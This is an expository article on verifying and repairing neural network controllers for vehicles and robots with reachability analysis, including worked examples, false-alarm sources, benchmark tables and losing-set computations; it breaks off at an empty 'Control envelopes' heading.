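# Repairing neural network controllers with reachability analysis

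## What counts as repairing a neural controller?

A neural network controller is a trained function that maps a physical system's measured state to an action, such as how hard to brake. Engineers commonly train one by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, or by making it imitate an existing controller. Neither method proves that the controller is safe. Repairing the controller means changing it after training so that it passes a mathematical safety check it previously failed, while keeping as much of its behaviour as possible. Here the check is reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system could visit under the controller's actions.

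### The closed loop

The plant is the physical system under control, such as a car approaching an obstacle. A mathematical model describes how the plant's state, here the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle, changes over time. The controller, also called the policy, turns each measured state into a command to brake or accelerate. The command changes the speed and distance, which then determine the next command. The plant and controller together form the closed loop.

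Neural controllers usually run on digital hardware, so the standard model updates the action only at fixed intervals and keeps it constant in between. Control engineers call this zero-order hold. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) uses this model. For example, a car's brake stays where the last command put it until the next command arrives, even if the situation changes.

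A safety question about the closed loop specifies an initial set (the distances and speeds at which a car may start), an unsafe set (the states it must never enter, such as contact with an obstacle), a safe set (the states it must stay in) and a horizon (the number of control steps for which safety must hold). *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from a yearly competition of verification tools in which a car starts 79 to 100 metres behind another car that suddenly slows down. A neural network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the rear car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. From every state in the initial set, the rear car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds, and it must do so for five seconds, or 50 control steps.

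Examining the network alone would not settle such a question. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise verification, which examines a policy's individual decisions, from multi-step verification, which follows the policy and its environment over time. A policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety, because small errors compound over a long run. This difference matters for repair because the engineer knows which output to correct after a failed step-wise check, whereas a collision in a closed loop may come many commands after the mistake.

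### Reachable sets and certified safety

Write $\pi$ for the controller, $X_0$ for the initial set and $U$ for the unsafe set. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, build their definitions from two operations. $\mathrm{Post}(S,a)$ is the set of states in which the plant can be at the end of one control interval if it starts in $S$ and the action $a$ stays fixed. $\mathrm{Tube}(S,a)$ is the set of all states it can pass through during that interval. The states reachable after exactly $k+1$ steps follow from those reachable after $k$:

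$$X_{k+1}=\bigcup_{x\in X_k}\mathrm{Post}(\{x\},\pi(x))$$

The reachable set for a horizon of $T$ steps collects everything the closed loop visits on the way, between updates as well as at them:

$$R_T=\bigcup_{k=0}^{T-1}\;\bigcup_{x\in X_k}\mathrm{Tube}(\{x\},\pi(x))$$

The tube matters because a fast car could be in front of a narrow obstacle at one update and past it at the next, so checking only the update times would miss the crash. Some repair work uses discrete-time plant models, which have no states between steps, so a certificate based on one covers only the update times.

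Nobody can compute these sets exactly for general nonlinear plants. Verifiers compute over-approximations instead, $\hat X_k\supseteq X_k$ and $\hat R_T\supseteq R_T$, which contain every truly reachable state and possibly others. The controller is *certified safe to horizon $T$* if

$$\hat R_T\cap U=\emptyset .$$

If the over-approximation $\hat R_T$ does not intersect the unsafe set $U$, neither does the true reachable set. The check is therefore sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe closed loop safe, as long as the model describes the plant correctly. However, an overlap between $\hat R_T$ and $U$ may be a false alarm, because $\hat R_T$ can include states that no trajectory of the model reaches.

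A certificate for $T$ steps leaves step $T+1$ open. It extends to all time if the computation arrives at an inductive fixed point, a step $k$ at which

$$\hat X_{k+1}\subseteq \hat X_k \quad\text{and}\quad \hat R_{k+1}\cap U=\emptyset .$$

The argument is by induction. The verifier computes $\hat X_{k+1}$ so that it covers every successor of every state in $\hat X_k$. If $\hat X_{k+1}$ lies inside $\hat X_k$, a trajectory that is in $\hat X_k$ now will be in $\hat X_k$ again after one step, and so after every later step. The second condition ensures that nothing unsafe happens during a step that starts in $\hat X_k$, so all later steps are safe too.

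Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, give an example with a simple vehicle that has a position and a heading. The box that bounds the vehicle's states at step 23 lay inside the box for step 22. The step-22 box covered positions from about 8.4 to 13.9 in one direction and from about −0.6 to 0.5 in the other, around the goal and clear of both obstacles, so a vehicle that enters the box stays clear of them from then on. To obtain this fixed point, Chaudhury and colleagues had to add a term to the training objective. Without it, the computed sets often kept growing or moved past the goal.

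A controller can also satisfy a safety requirement without doing anything useful, for example by keeping a car parked. Reach-avoid tasks therefore add a goal set, though definitions vary in strictness. In *Verification in the Loop*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) require the system to avoid the unsafe set throughout the time limit and to reach the goal at some moment within it. One task in the ARCH competition has stricter timing, requiring a robot to avoid an obstacle for six seconds and be in the goal region at the end. Kresse and colleagues use a weaker definition, in which the system must avoid the unsafe set until it enters the goal, where the task ends. A trajectory that never reaches the goal need only stay safe up to the horizon, so a robot that stands still in a safe spot outside the goal would satisfy this definition but not Wang and colleagues'.

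### Why simulation cannot replace the check

Safety in the sense above must hold for all initial states, and there are infinitely many of them. Simulating the controller from many initial states and looking for collisions takes less computation than proving safety, but it cannot cover them all.

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, measured how much sampling can miss. They studied policies for the cart-pole, a cart that has to move back and forth to keep a pole upright. The policies were decision trees, which pick an action through a series of threshold tests. Trees are easier to verify than neural networks, but sampling has the same limits for both. They took six policies with near-maximal average reward and tried to verify each for 200 steps. None passed, and for one the proof reached only 27 steps. For another, they simulated $10^8$ starting states and found that 12 led to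 a real violation. At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes has roughly one chance in 8,000 of finding a failure. All six policies passed when the horizon was only ten steps, so a short proof can be as misleading as a small sample.

A rate of 12 failures in a hundred million may be good enough for some applications, though König and colleagues hold that no probabilistic guarantee suffices where failures are dangerous. The rate also depends on how the tester draws the starting states. If the cart starts near the bad states more often in actual use than in the test, it will fail more often than the measured rate.

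Simulation remains useful for finding faults. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) use the term "falsification" for the deliberate search for a violating input. They note that it is effective at exposing bugs but gives no guarantee when it finds none. The verification tool CORA combines simulation with reachability analysis. According to Sasaki and colleagues, it first simulates random runs. If one of them breaks the specification, CORA recomputes that run with reachability analysis, because ordinary simulation is inexact. If none does, it attempts a proof. It then returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". In the 2026 competition, CORA verified the car-following controller described above in about three seconds and falsified an airplane controller in about seven. On a spacecraft-docking controller, it ran for 95 seconds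 and returned "unknown".

Repair can start from a verification result of "falsified" or "unknown", and "unknown" is harder to handle. Kresse and colleagues had a car controller that caused no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs but failed verification at the third control step. They leave open whether the verifier had found a rare real failure or a false alarm. In either case, an engineer who needs a certificate has to eliminate the overlap between the computed reachable set and the unsafe set, by changing the controller or computing tighter reachable sets.

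### The repair problem

A repair problem consists of a trained controller $\pi_0$, a plant model from which a verifier can compute sound over-approximations, an initial set, an unsafe set, sometimes a goal set, and a limit on the number of steps to verify. The task is to find a controller $\pi'$ that is certified safe and behaves as much like $\pi_0$ as possible.

Without the second aim, staying close to the original controller, the problem would often be trivial. A car that always brakes to a halt avoids most obstacles, but it doesn't do what the network was trained to do. Unlike certification, closeness to the original has no precise definition. Kresse and colleagues measure how much of the controller's behaviour changed and how far its actions moved on average. König and colleagues track the average reward, which can stay level while individual actions change a good deal.

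The obvious alternative to repair is to discard the failed controller and train another. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, warn of resource-intensive cycles of training, failed certification and retraining. Wang and colleagues add that adjusting the training of a neural controller often affects its safety in ways the designer cannot predict. König and colleagues object that training and verification both take a lot of computation, and that training independent candidates until one passes repeats both each time. It also discards what the failed check revealed about which states lead to failure. This argument is sensible, but König and colleagues do not measure the saving directly. They compare against further training of the same policy without the verifier's information, not against training new policies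 from scratch.

Another alternative leaves the controller as it is and adds a shield, a separate component that monitors the controller at runtime and overrides actions it classes as unsafe. The learned controller then needs no proof of its own, but the shield does, as König and colleagues point out, and it has to stay in place for as long as the system operates. The shield must also keep the system out of the losing set, the states from which no sequence of actions can avoid the unsafe set forever. A car that is already going too fast to stop is in the losing set even if its next state is safe, so a shield that looks only one step ahead intervenes too late.

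In repair, the engineer finds the necessary interventions before deployment, builds them into the controller and verifies the result. The deployed system then needs no run-time safety computations or backup controller. The boundary between repair and shielding is not sharp, however. Kresse and colleagues describe their repaired controller as close to a sparse shield compiled in advance, since it overrides the original policy only in a finite number of regions.

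### Verify, locate, change, verify again

Repair methods share a basic loop. Suppose the verifier computes a reachable set for the car that touches the obstacle at step 30. The repair procedure traces this overlap back to a counterexample region, a set of earlier states that the verifier has linked to the possible collision. The procedure then changes what the controller does in that region, for example by making it brake sooner, and runs the verifier again. This second run is necessary because a car that brakes sooner passes through speeds and distances that the previous computation may not have covered, and some of these could lead to a new violation. The loop ends when the verifier certifies the controller, the procedure exhausts its budget, or the procedure finds no further change to try.

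There are four main ways to make the change. One is to retrain on the counterexample regions. König and colleagues fine-tune the policy, continuing its training from its current parameters, and start half of the new episodes inside those regions so that it trains on situations where it might fail.

A second way is to put the reachable set into the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Wang and colleagues use the distance between the reachable set and the unsafe set, or the size of their overlap if they intersect, and adjust the controller's parameters to push the sets apart. Chaudhury and colleagues and Shen and Chou make the reachability computation differentiable, so the training algorithm can directly calculate how each parameter affects the computed set. These three groups mainly train controllers to pass the reachability check, but the same kind of loss can also help fine-tune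 a controller that has failed it.

Constrained optimisation makes the required behaviour a condition that the new parameters must satisfy, whereas a loss only encourages it. Kresse and colleagues cite 2022 work by Ulices Santa Cruz, James Ferlez and Yasser Shoukry that corrects a controller at a known counterexample while preserving chosen properties of its behaviour elsewhere.

The remaining option is to edit actions exactly. Kresse and colleagues repair controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and output a single action throughout each cell. Their procedure replaces the action in selected cells and leaves the output in all the others unchanged. Retraining cannot guarantee this, because changing a network's shared parameters can alter its output anywhere. The method requires a controller with such cells, but the output of most neural controllers varies continuously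 with the state.

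## How are reachable sets computed, and when is an alarm false?

When a computed reachable set overlaps the unsafe set, telling a real violation from a false alarm requires some knowledge of how the verifier computes reachable sets.

### One step of set propagation

Most verifiers work forward one control step at a time. They start from a box of states, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each state variable, and bound all the actions the network could output for states in the box. They then pass the box and the action bounds through the plant model to get a new box that contains every possible next state. The next step starts from the new box.

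The simplest way to bound the network's outputs is interval bound propagation. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function, often the ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. Given an interval for each input, the verifier computes the smallest and largest possible sums, then applies the ReLU to both to get an interval for the neuron's output. It repeats this layer by layer until it has an interval for each action.

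A one-dimensional example is small enough to work by hand. The state $x$ is a single number that the controller should bring to zero. The plant is $x'=x+u$, where $x'$ is the next state, and the network computes

$$u=-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

which equals $-0.5x$ for every $x$. Each step therefore halves the state. From the initial set $[-1,1]$, the true reachable sets are $[-0.5,0.5]$ after one step and $[-0.25,0.25]$ after two. If safety requires $|x|\le 2$, this closed loop is safe by a wide margin.

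With interval bound propagation, both ReLU terms lie in $[0,1]$, so $u$ lies in $[-0.5,0.5]$, and adding this to the interval for $x$ gives $[-1.5,1.5]$ for the new state. In the next step, $u$ lies in $[-0.75,0.75]$ and the new state in $[-2.25,2.25]$. This crosses the limit of 2, so the verifier raises a false alarm at step two. After $k$ steps, the computed interval extends to $1.5^k$, while the true one extends only to $0.5^k$.

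### Where the extra states come from

The interval for $u$ was exact at the first step because the network outputs both $-0.5$ and $0.5$ for states in $[-1,1]$, so a better analysis of its output range would not help. The error enters when the verifier adds $x$ and $u$ as if they were independent. A next state of 1.5 would need $x=1$ and $u=0.5$ together, but the network outputs 0.5 only at $x=-1$. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) calls this loss of information the dependency problem and describes it as a fundamental issue for methods that bound networks. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) makes the same objection to verifiers that first bound the controls and then apply both extremes at every state. Controllers that output a single action throughout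 each cell of the state space avoid the problem, because $u$ then does not depend on $x$ within a cell.

The other source of error is the wrapping effect, which builds up over several steps. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) describes it as the result of repeatedly over-approximating an over-approximation. In the example, step two starts from $[-1.5,1.5]$, although the closed loop can only be in $[-0.5,0.5]$ by then. If step two had started from the true set, the same interval arithmetic would have given $[-0.75,0.75]$ and raised no alarm.

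With two or more state variables, wrapping can occur even if the verifier tracks exactly how the action depends on the state. Suppose the closed loop rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the tilted square is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the original. The next step rotates this larger box and wraps it again. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

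Vehicles that turn produce this kind of rotation. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares NNV, a verifier that propagates sets, with a method that solves an equation on a fixed grid of states and so has no sets to wrap. On a rover model, NNV's sets were 1.9 to 3.2 times more conservative, and the ratio grew as errors accumulated. But the size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The rover's grid has 100 points along each of three variables, or a million in total, and six variables at the same resolution would need a trillion.

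### Keeping track of how the action depends on the state

Linear relaxation reduces the dependency error by bounding the action with linear functions of the state instead of two constants. A ReLU whose input $z$ ranges over $[l,h]$, with $l<0<h$, lies below the straight line that joins its values at the two ends and above any line $\alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{h\,(z-l)}{h-l}.$$

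On $[-1,1]$ the upper line is $(z+1)/2$. Choosing $\alpha=1$ for both ReLUs in the example and combining the lines gives

$$-0.75x-0.25\;\le\;u\;\le\;-0.75x+0.25 .$$

The verifier now adds $x$ before it substitutes any numbers. The next state lies between $0.25x-0.25$ and $0.25x+0.25$, and over $[-1,1]$ these bounds give $[-0.5,0.5]$, which is the true set. With $\alpha=0$ the same calculation gives $[-1,1]$, which is looser but still doesn't cause a false alarm. Any slope in the range is sound, so a verifier can search for the one that gives the tightest bounds. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes gradient methods for this search, and gradients through such bounds can also help train the controller. Real networks have many ReLUs in several layers, and even the best slopes usually leave some error.

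CROWN, a widely used algorithm for linear relaxation, reduces to interval bound propagation when all the slopes are set to zero, as *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Coogan and Harapanahalli, 2023) points out. The paper also notes that the bounds tighten as the input box shrinks, because a straight line fits a curve better over a shorter stretch.

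Zonotopes and Taylor models address both kinds of error by using richer shapes than boxes. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between $-1$ and 1. If the state and the action share a coefficient, the terms containing it can cancel when the verifier adds them. A linear map such as a rotation turns a zonotope into another zonotope exactly, so the computed set for the rotating square does not grow. Each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative adds new vectors, and the verifier must eventually merge some of them to keep the computation manageable.

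A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the initial state, plus an interval that covers the remaining error. It can represent curved sets that zonotopes fit badly, but it takes more computation. The error interval also grows, so a verifier may occasionally need to absorb it into a new polynomial, an operation called shrink wrapping. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) reports that shrink wrapping works well for systems with few state variables but adds a lot of error for systems with many.

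### Splitting the box and looking several steps ahead

A verifier can also keep its simple intervals and apply them to smaller boxes, which is called partitioning. If it splits $[-1,1]$ at zero in the example, $[0,1]$ leads to $[-0.5,1]$ and $[-1,0]$ leads to $[-1,0.5]$. Their union is $[-1,1]$, the set from which the step started. That set is therefore an inductive fixed point, and the closed loop is certified safe for all time.

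The proof works only if the verifier merges the pieces and splits at zero again at every step. If it splits only once and follows the pieces separately, $[0,1]$ becomes $[-0.5,1]$, then $[-1,1.25]$, then $[-1.625,1.75]$, and crosses the limit at step four. The interval method makes each piece 1.5 times as wide at every step, so a finer initial partition only delays the false alarm. Doubling the number of pieces delays it by fewer than two steps.

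Akinwande and colleagues' verifier, CLIPPER, can split sets at later steps as well as at the start. On two benchmarks, with the same budget of 96 pieces, splitting at later steps made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the initial set, but took 15 to 25 per cent more computing time.

The main obstacle to partitioning is the number of pieces. Cutting every dimension of a box into ten gives 100 pieces with two state variables and a million with six. Partitioning can still be worthwhile when each piece takes little time to process. Everett and colleagues replaced a slow optimisation method with a faster but looser one based on linear programming, and used part of the time saved to split the initial set. Their bounds were ten times tighter and took half the time to compute.

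Another way to reduce wrapping is to bound several steps at once. Rober and How call such a calculation symbolic, and call a calculation concrete if it covers one step and starts from the previous box. A symbolic calculation over five steps treats five copies of the network and plant as one long function and bounds the state at step five directly from the state at step zero, without forming boxes in between. For the rotating square, two steps add up to a turn of 90 degrees, which maps the square onto itself, so the box from a two-step symbolic calculation doesn't grow. But the function becomes longer with every step it covers, and bounding it takes more time and memory.

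### Refining only near a constraint

A loose reachable set causes no false alarm if it is far from the unsafe set. Rober and How base CARV (Constraint-Aware Refinement for Verification) on this observation. CARV computes concrete sets until one touches the unsafe set. It then recomputes that set symbolically from an earlier one, trying short spans before longer ones, up to a user-chosen maximum number of steps. If this removes the overlap, CARV returns to concrete steps. If not, it builds a chain of long symbolic steps back to the initial set. If the overlap remains, CARV stops without verifying safety.

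Rober and How tested CARV on a double integrator (a point mass with a position and a velocity) over 30 steps and on a ground robot that steers around two obstacles over 52 steps. *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, 2025) adds a test on a quadrotor with six state variables.

| Method | Double integrator | Ground robot | Quadrotor |
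|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioning | 20.79 s | 540.10 s | not verified |
| Symbolic bounds from the start | 29.42 s | out of memory | not verified |
| Symbolic bounds on a fixed schedule | not verified (1.77 s) | not verified (9.71 s) | not verified (35.41 s) |
| CARV | 3.11 s | 9.32 s | 32.48 s |

On the ground robot, partitioning needed 648 pieces and 33,696 calculations, and used all 32 gigabytes of the computer's memory. CARV used only concrete steps until step 35, when a set touched the second obstacle. The fixed schedule is somewhat better than it looks in the table, because it succeeded with a symbolic calculation every eight steps. It failed with one every ten steps, and at every other interval longer than eight that Rober and How tried. CARV verified the robot with every maximum of eight steps or more.

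They also enlarged the obstacles until each method failed. No method based on boxes could verify that the robot was safe once the added radius reached about 0.33. CARV could verify safety up to an increase of 0.29 when it looked 24 steps ahead, and the partition used in the first test could do so up to 0.11. The fixed schedule failed at an increase of 0.002. The robot and its controller were the same in all the tests, so whether an alarm appeared depended on the method as well as on the gap between the robot and the obstacle.

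### Why no verifier can avoid false alarms altogether

No algorithm can compute the exact reachable set in general. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove that it is undecidable whether a closed loop ever reaches a given set, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every network and plant. This holds even when the plant just copies the network's output and makes it the next state.

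The proof makes the closed loop run a computer program. A two-counter machine has a list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it eventually stops. Schilling and Zimmermann store the current line number and the two counters as a state with three variables, and build a ReLU network that computes their next values. Feeding the output back as the next state runs the program. If the unsafe set consists of the states whose line number is that of the stop instruction, the closed loop becomes unsafe exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that always decided safety could therefore decide whether any such program stops, which is impossible. Six hidden layers and a single initial state are enough for the proof.

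The result depends on an unlimited number of steps. A ReLU network maps a set with flat faces to a finite collection of such sets. If the plant does the same, an algorithm can compute all the sets reachable within a fixed number of steps. By repeatedly increasing that number, the algorithm will eventually find any reachable unsafe state, but it may run forever if the system is safe. A sound verifier for unlimited time that always finishes must therefore fail to certify some safe controllers.

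Exact computation can be impractical even over a fixed horizon. Deciding whether a single pass through a ReLU network can produce an output in a given set is NP-complete, so every known exact algorithm can take exponentially long in the worst case. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes exact sets with hybrid zonotopes, which can represent each ReLU's two pieces separately. Their complexity grows with the number of ReLUs that could be on either piece, which increases with the size of the initial set, the size of the network and the number of steps. To limit this growth, the method replaces some exact ReLUs with the triangle between the linear bounds described above, which makes the result an over-approximation again.

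Other verifiers encode the network and plant together as one optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables for the pieces. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) write in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that these combinatorial methods are more precise, while methods that propagate sets usually scale to more state variables. Propagating sets can also be much faster. In the tests of CLIPPER, two combinatorial verifiers took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds on a model of a steered vehicle, while CORA, which propagates zonotopes, took 13 seconds.

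### What current verifiers manage

In the broadest recent comparison, the 2026 ARCH competition, Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved extension of zonotopes. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant, and CROWN-Reach combines linear relaxation with Taylor models. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as updating its action continuously instead of holding it between control steps, so it analyzes a different system from the other three. On a single-pendulum benchmark, immrax found a real violation under continuous feedback, while the other three tools verified the version in which the controller holds its action.

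The results below come from the three tools that use the standard model. Times are for successful proofs.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Steered vehicle (unicycle) | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
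| Robot navigation, robust controller | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |

A tool can return "unknown" for a safe controller, as happened with the double pendulum and the quadrotor. CORA could not decide the double-pendulum case, but the other two tools proved that controller safe after dividing the initial set into 225 and 72 pieces. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor for the full initial set, only for one a hundred times smaller in each of six dimensions. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the controller safe for the full set, though CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour.

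The docking benchmark remains unsolved. Simulated trajectories look stable, but CORA's computed set grows uncontrollably, and JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of initial velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety requirement, in which the permitted speed depends nonlinearly on the distance between the spacecraft. On a cart-pole that updates its action every 0.02 seconds and must be steady after eight seconds, CORA took 227 seconds and required shrinking the initial set to 40 per cent of its width in each dimension, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original volume. Small errors can accumulate over so many control steps.

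All these networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues reported progress with CLIPPER on the 2025 versions of the benchmarks, converted to discrete time. In four of the 12 problems, the controllers violate the requirements. CLIPPER certified six of the other eight. It took half a second to certify the car-following controller, while CORA took 60 seconds. CLIPPER and every other tool in the comparison failed on the quadrotor and docking problems. CORA was faster on the vehicle and navigation problems, probably because the reachable sets rotate as the vehicle turns and CLIPPER wraps them in upright boxes.

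In the navigation benchmark, both controllers steer the same robot past the same obstacle, but the robust one was easier for every tool to verify because its training had taken whole sets of states into account. Changing the controller can therefore turn "unknown" into "verified" even if the original controller was safe.

### What a false alarm does to a repair

A repair procedure that receives a false alarm will try to correct behaviour that is already safe. False alarms are most likely for safe controllers that pass close to a limit. Rober gives the example of a network trained to imitate an optimising controller, which uses the available space efficiently and so runs very near a constraint. Such a controller may perform well and still be hard to verify. Training it against an enlarged unsafe set would leave more room for the verifier's error, but could make it needlessly cautious.

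If neither simulation nor tighter bounds can show whether an alarm is false, changing the controller may be less work than continuing to refine the sets. The controller is then changed to make up for the verifier's imprecision, even though it may already be safe.

The one-dimensional example shows how much a false alarm can lead a repair to weaken a controller. Suppose a repair procedure may change the strength $k$ of the controller $u=-kx$, again built from two ReLUs, and checks it with plain intervals. The computed set grows by a factor of $1+k$ at each step, so a stronger correction towards zero looks more dangerous. To stay within $|x|\le2$ for two steps, the procedure must reduce $k$ from 0.5 to about 0.41, and for ten steps to about 0.07. The only controller of this form that passes for every horizon has $k=0$ and does nothing. Linear bounds would have certified the original controller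 unchanged.

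## Why must a repair often act before the step that fails?

If a computed reachable set first touches the unsafe set in the seventh control period, the repair may have to change the controller's action in an earlier period, because by the seventh it could be too late for any action to help.

### A car that brakes one step late

A car is 45 metres from a wall and driving towards it at 20 m/s. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², and its controller chooses a new action every 0.5 seconds. Stopping from speed $v$ at a constant deceleration $b$ takes $v^2/2b$, which here is 40 metres. If the car brakes fully at once, it stops five metres from the wall.

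Now suppose the controller coasts for one step and brakes fully from then on. The car covers 10 metres while coasting, which leaves 35 metres, but it needs 40 metres to stop. It hits the wall at $\sqrt{20^2-2\cdot 5\cdot 35}\approx 7$ m/s, about 3.1 seconds after the start, in the seventh control period.

At the beginning of that period the car is 0.6 metres from the wall and moving at 7.5 m/s. It would need 5.6 metres to stop, so changing the seventh action cannot prevent the crash. The car already brakes as hard as it can during the second to sixth actions, so only a different first action could have prevented it.

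A rule against actions that lead directly to an unsafe state would not catch the mistake. Coasting takes the car to a point 35 metres from the wall, which is safe. The rule first applies in the seventh period, when every available action breaks it.

A deceleration of about 2.4 m/s² in the first step is enough if the car brakes fully afterwards. This changes the original controller less than full braking in the first step would, so it suits a repair that should stay close to that controller.

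### The losing set and its complement

For a car moving towards the wall, the losing set $L^*$, from which no sequence of actions can avoid the unsafe set forever, consists of the states with

$$d<\frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the wall. The car enters the losing set during the first control period and hits the wall more than two and a half seconds later.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes the same situation, with a robot and a wall, using a value function $V$, the smallest future distance to the wall under the best possible control. While the robot approaches the wall, $V=d-v^2/2b$, and a negative value means that a collision is unavoidable. In the car example, $V$ starts at 5 metres and falls to −5 metres after one step of coasting. Full braking only keeps $V$ constant, so the car can no longer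 avoid the collision. At 20 m/s it could have coasted for a quarter of a second and still avoided a collision, but its controller acts only every half second.

The complement of the losing set is the largest controlled invariant set. A set $S$ is controlled invariant if, for every state $x$ in $S$, some action $a$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Tube}(\{x\},a)\cap U=\emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Post}(\{x\},a)\subseteq S .$$

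In words, from any state in $S$, some action keeps the system safe through the next control period and has it in $S$ again at the end. The controller can repeat this in every later period, so no state in such a set is losing. Conversely, if a state is not losing, some sequence of actions keeps the system safe forever, and none of the states the system reaches at the control steps is losing either.

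Both sets depend on the plant, the available actions and the unsafe set, but not on the controller. If the brakes could slow the car at only 4 m/s², the car would need 50 metres to stop and would start in the losing set. No repair of the controller could help, so the engineer would have to exclude that starting state or fit better brakes.

### From many steps to one

Suppose that an engineer knows a controlled invariant set $S$ that contains the initial set. To prove the controller $\pi$ safe for all time, it is enough to check for every $x$ in $S$ that

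$$\mathrm{Tube}(\{x\},\pi(x))\cap U=\emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Post}(\{x\},\pi(x))\subseteq S .$$

If the system starts in $S$ and each step returns it to $S$ without touching the unsafe set, the system always stays safe. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) prove this in a formal logic in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, for controllers that hold their action between updates. They note that the state may leave $S$ between updates, as long as it stays safe and returns by the next update.

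In the car example, coasting fails this check at the first step, because 35 metres is less than the required 40. This is the step that needs changing, so the engineer does not have to trace the crash back through six control periods. Errors from set propagation also do not build up, because the verifier computes only one step ahead. Since $S$ does not depend on the controller, it remains valid after each repair, whereas the inductive fixed point of a forward reachability computation holds for only one controller.

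The difficulty is finding $S$. Kresse and colleagues point out that repair methods that use only single-step constraints still require someone to reason about the future to obtain a set like $S$.

### Computing the losing set directly

In principle, a simple recursion finds the losing set. It starts with the unsafe set and adds every state from which all actions lead into the unsafe set during the next period or into the current losing set at its end. Then it repeats this with the enlarged set. For the car at 20 m/s, the recursion gives these distances:

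| Control periods considered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing if closer than (metres) | 9.4 | 17.5 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 34.4 | 37.5 | 39.4 | 40.0 |

After five rounds, the state 35 metres from the wall still appears safe, but the sixth round adds it to the losing set. The eighth round gives the final answer for 20 m/s, because a car at that speed can stop within eight periods. A car at 50 m/s needs 20 rounds, and without a speed limit the recursion would never finish. According to Hellwig and colleagues, it usually doesn't terminate for other systems either, and the set operations are practical only for systems with a few state variables.

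Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the value function on a grid instead. Derajić puts its practical limit at five or six state variables. Even within this limit, the result may not be sound. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) notes that standard solvers do not generally account for the error from replacing a continuous space with grid points. The computed losing set can therefore be too large in some places and too small in others.

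Tabbara and colleagues compute bounds on the value that hold for every state in a grid cell. If the lower bound is positive, the whole cell is safe. If the upper bound is negative, the whole cell is losing, although this bound requires a finite set of actions. Their method splits the undecided cells and recomputes the bounds. The resulting classifications are sound, but the number of state variables still limits the method, which they tested on systems with up to five.

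Some plants have an ordering of states that makes the computation much easier. For the car, being further from the wall or driving more slowly is never worse. If a state is safe, all slower and more distant states are safe too, so one threshold distance for each speed describes the whole safe set. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) uses binary search to find such thresholds, and computes invariant sets on three-dimensional grids of $10^9$ cells in under 50 milliseconds. But many plants have no such ordering. For a robot in front of an obstacle, pointing further left may be safer on one side of the obstacle and more dangerous on the other.

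Another option is to train a neural network to approximate the value function. Derajić did this for systems with up to 13 state variables, generating the training data with a search over extreme actions. The network lacks the guarantees of the exact value function, so a repair that relies on it still needs a separate proof.

### Control envelopes

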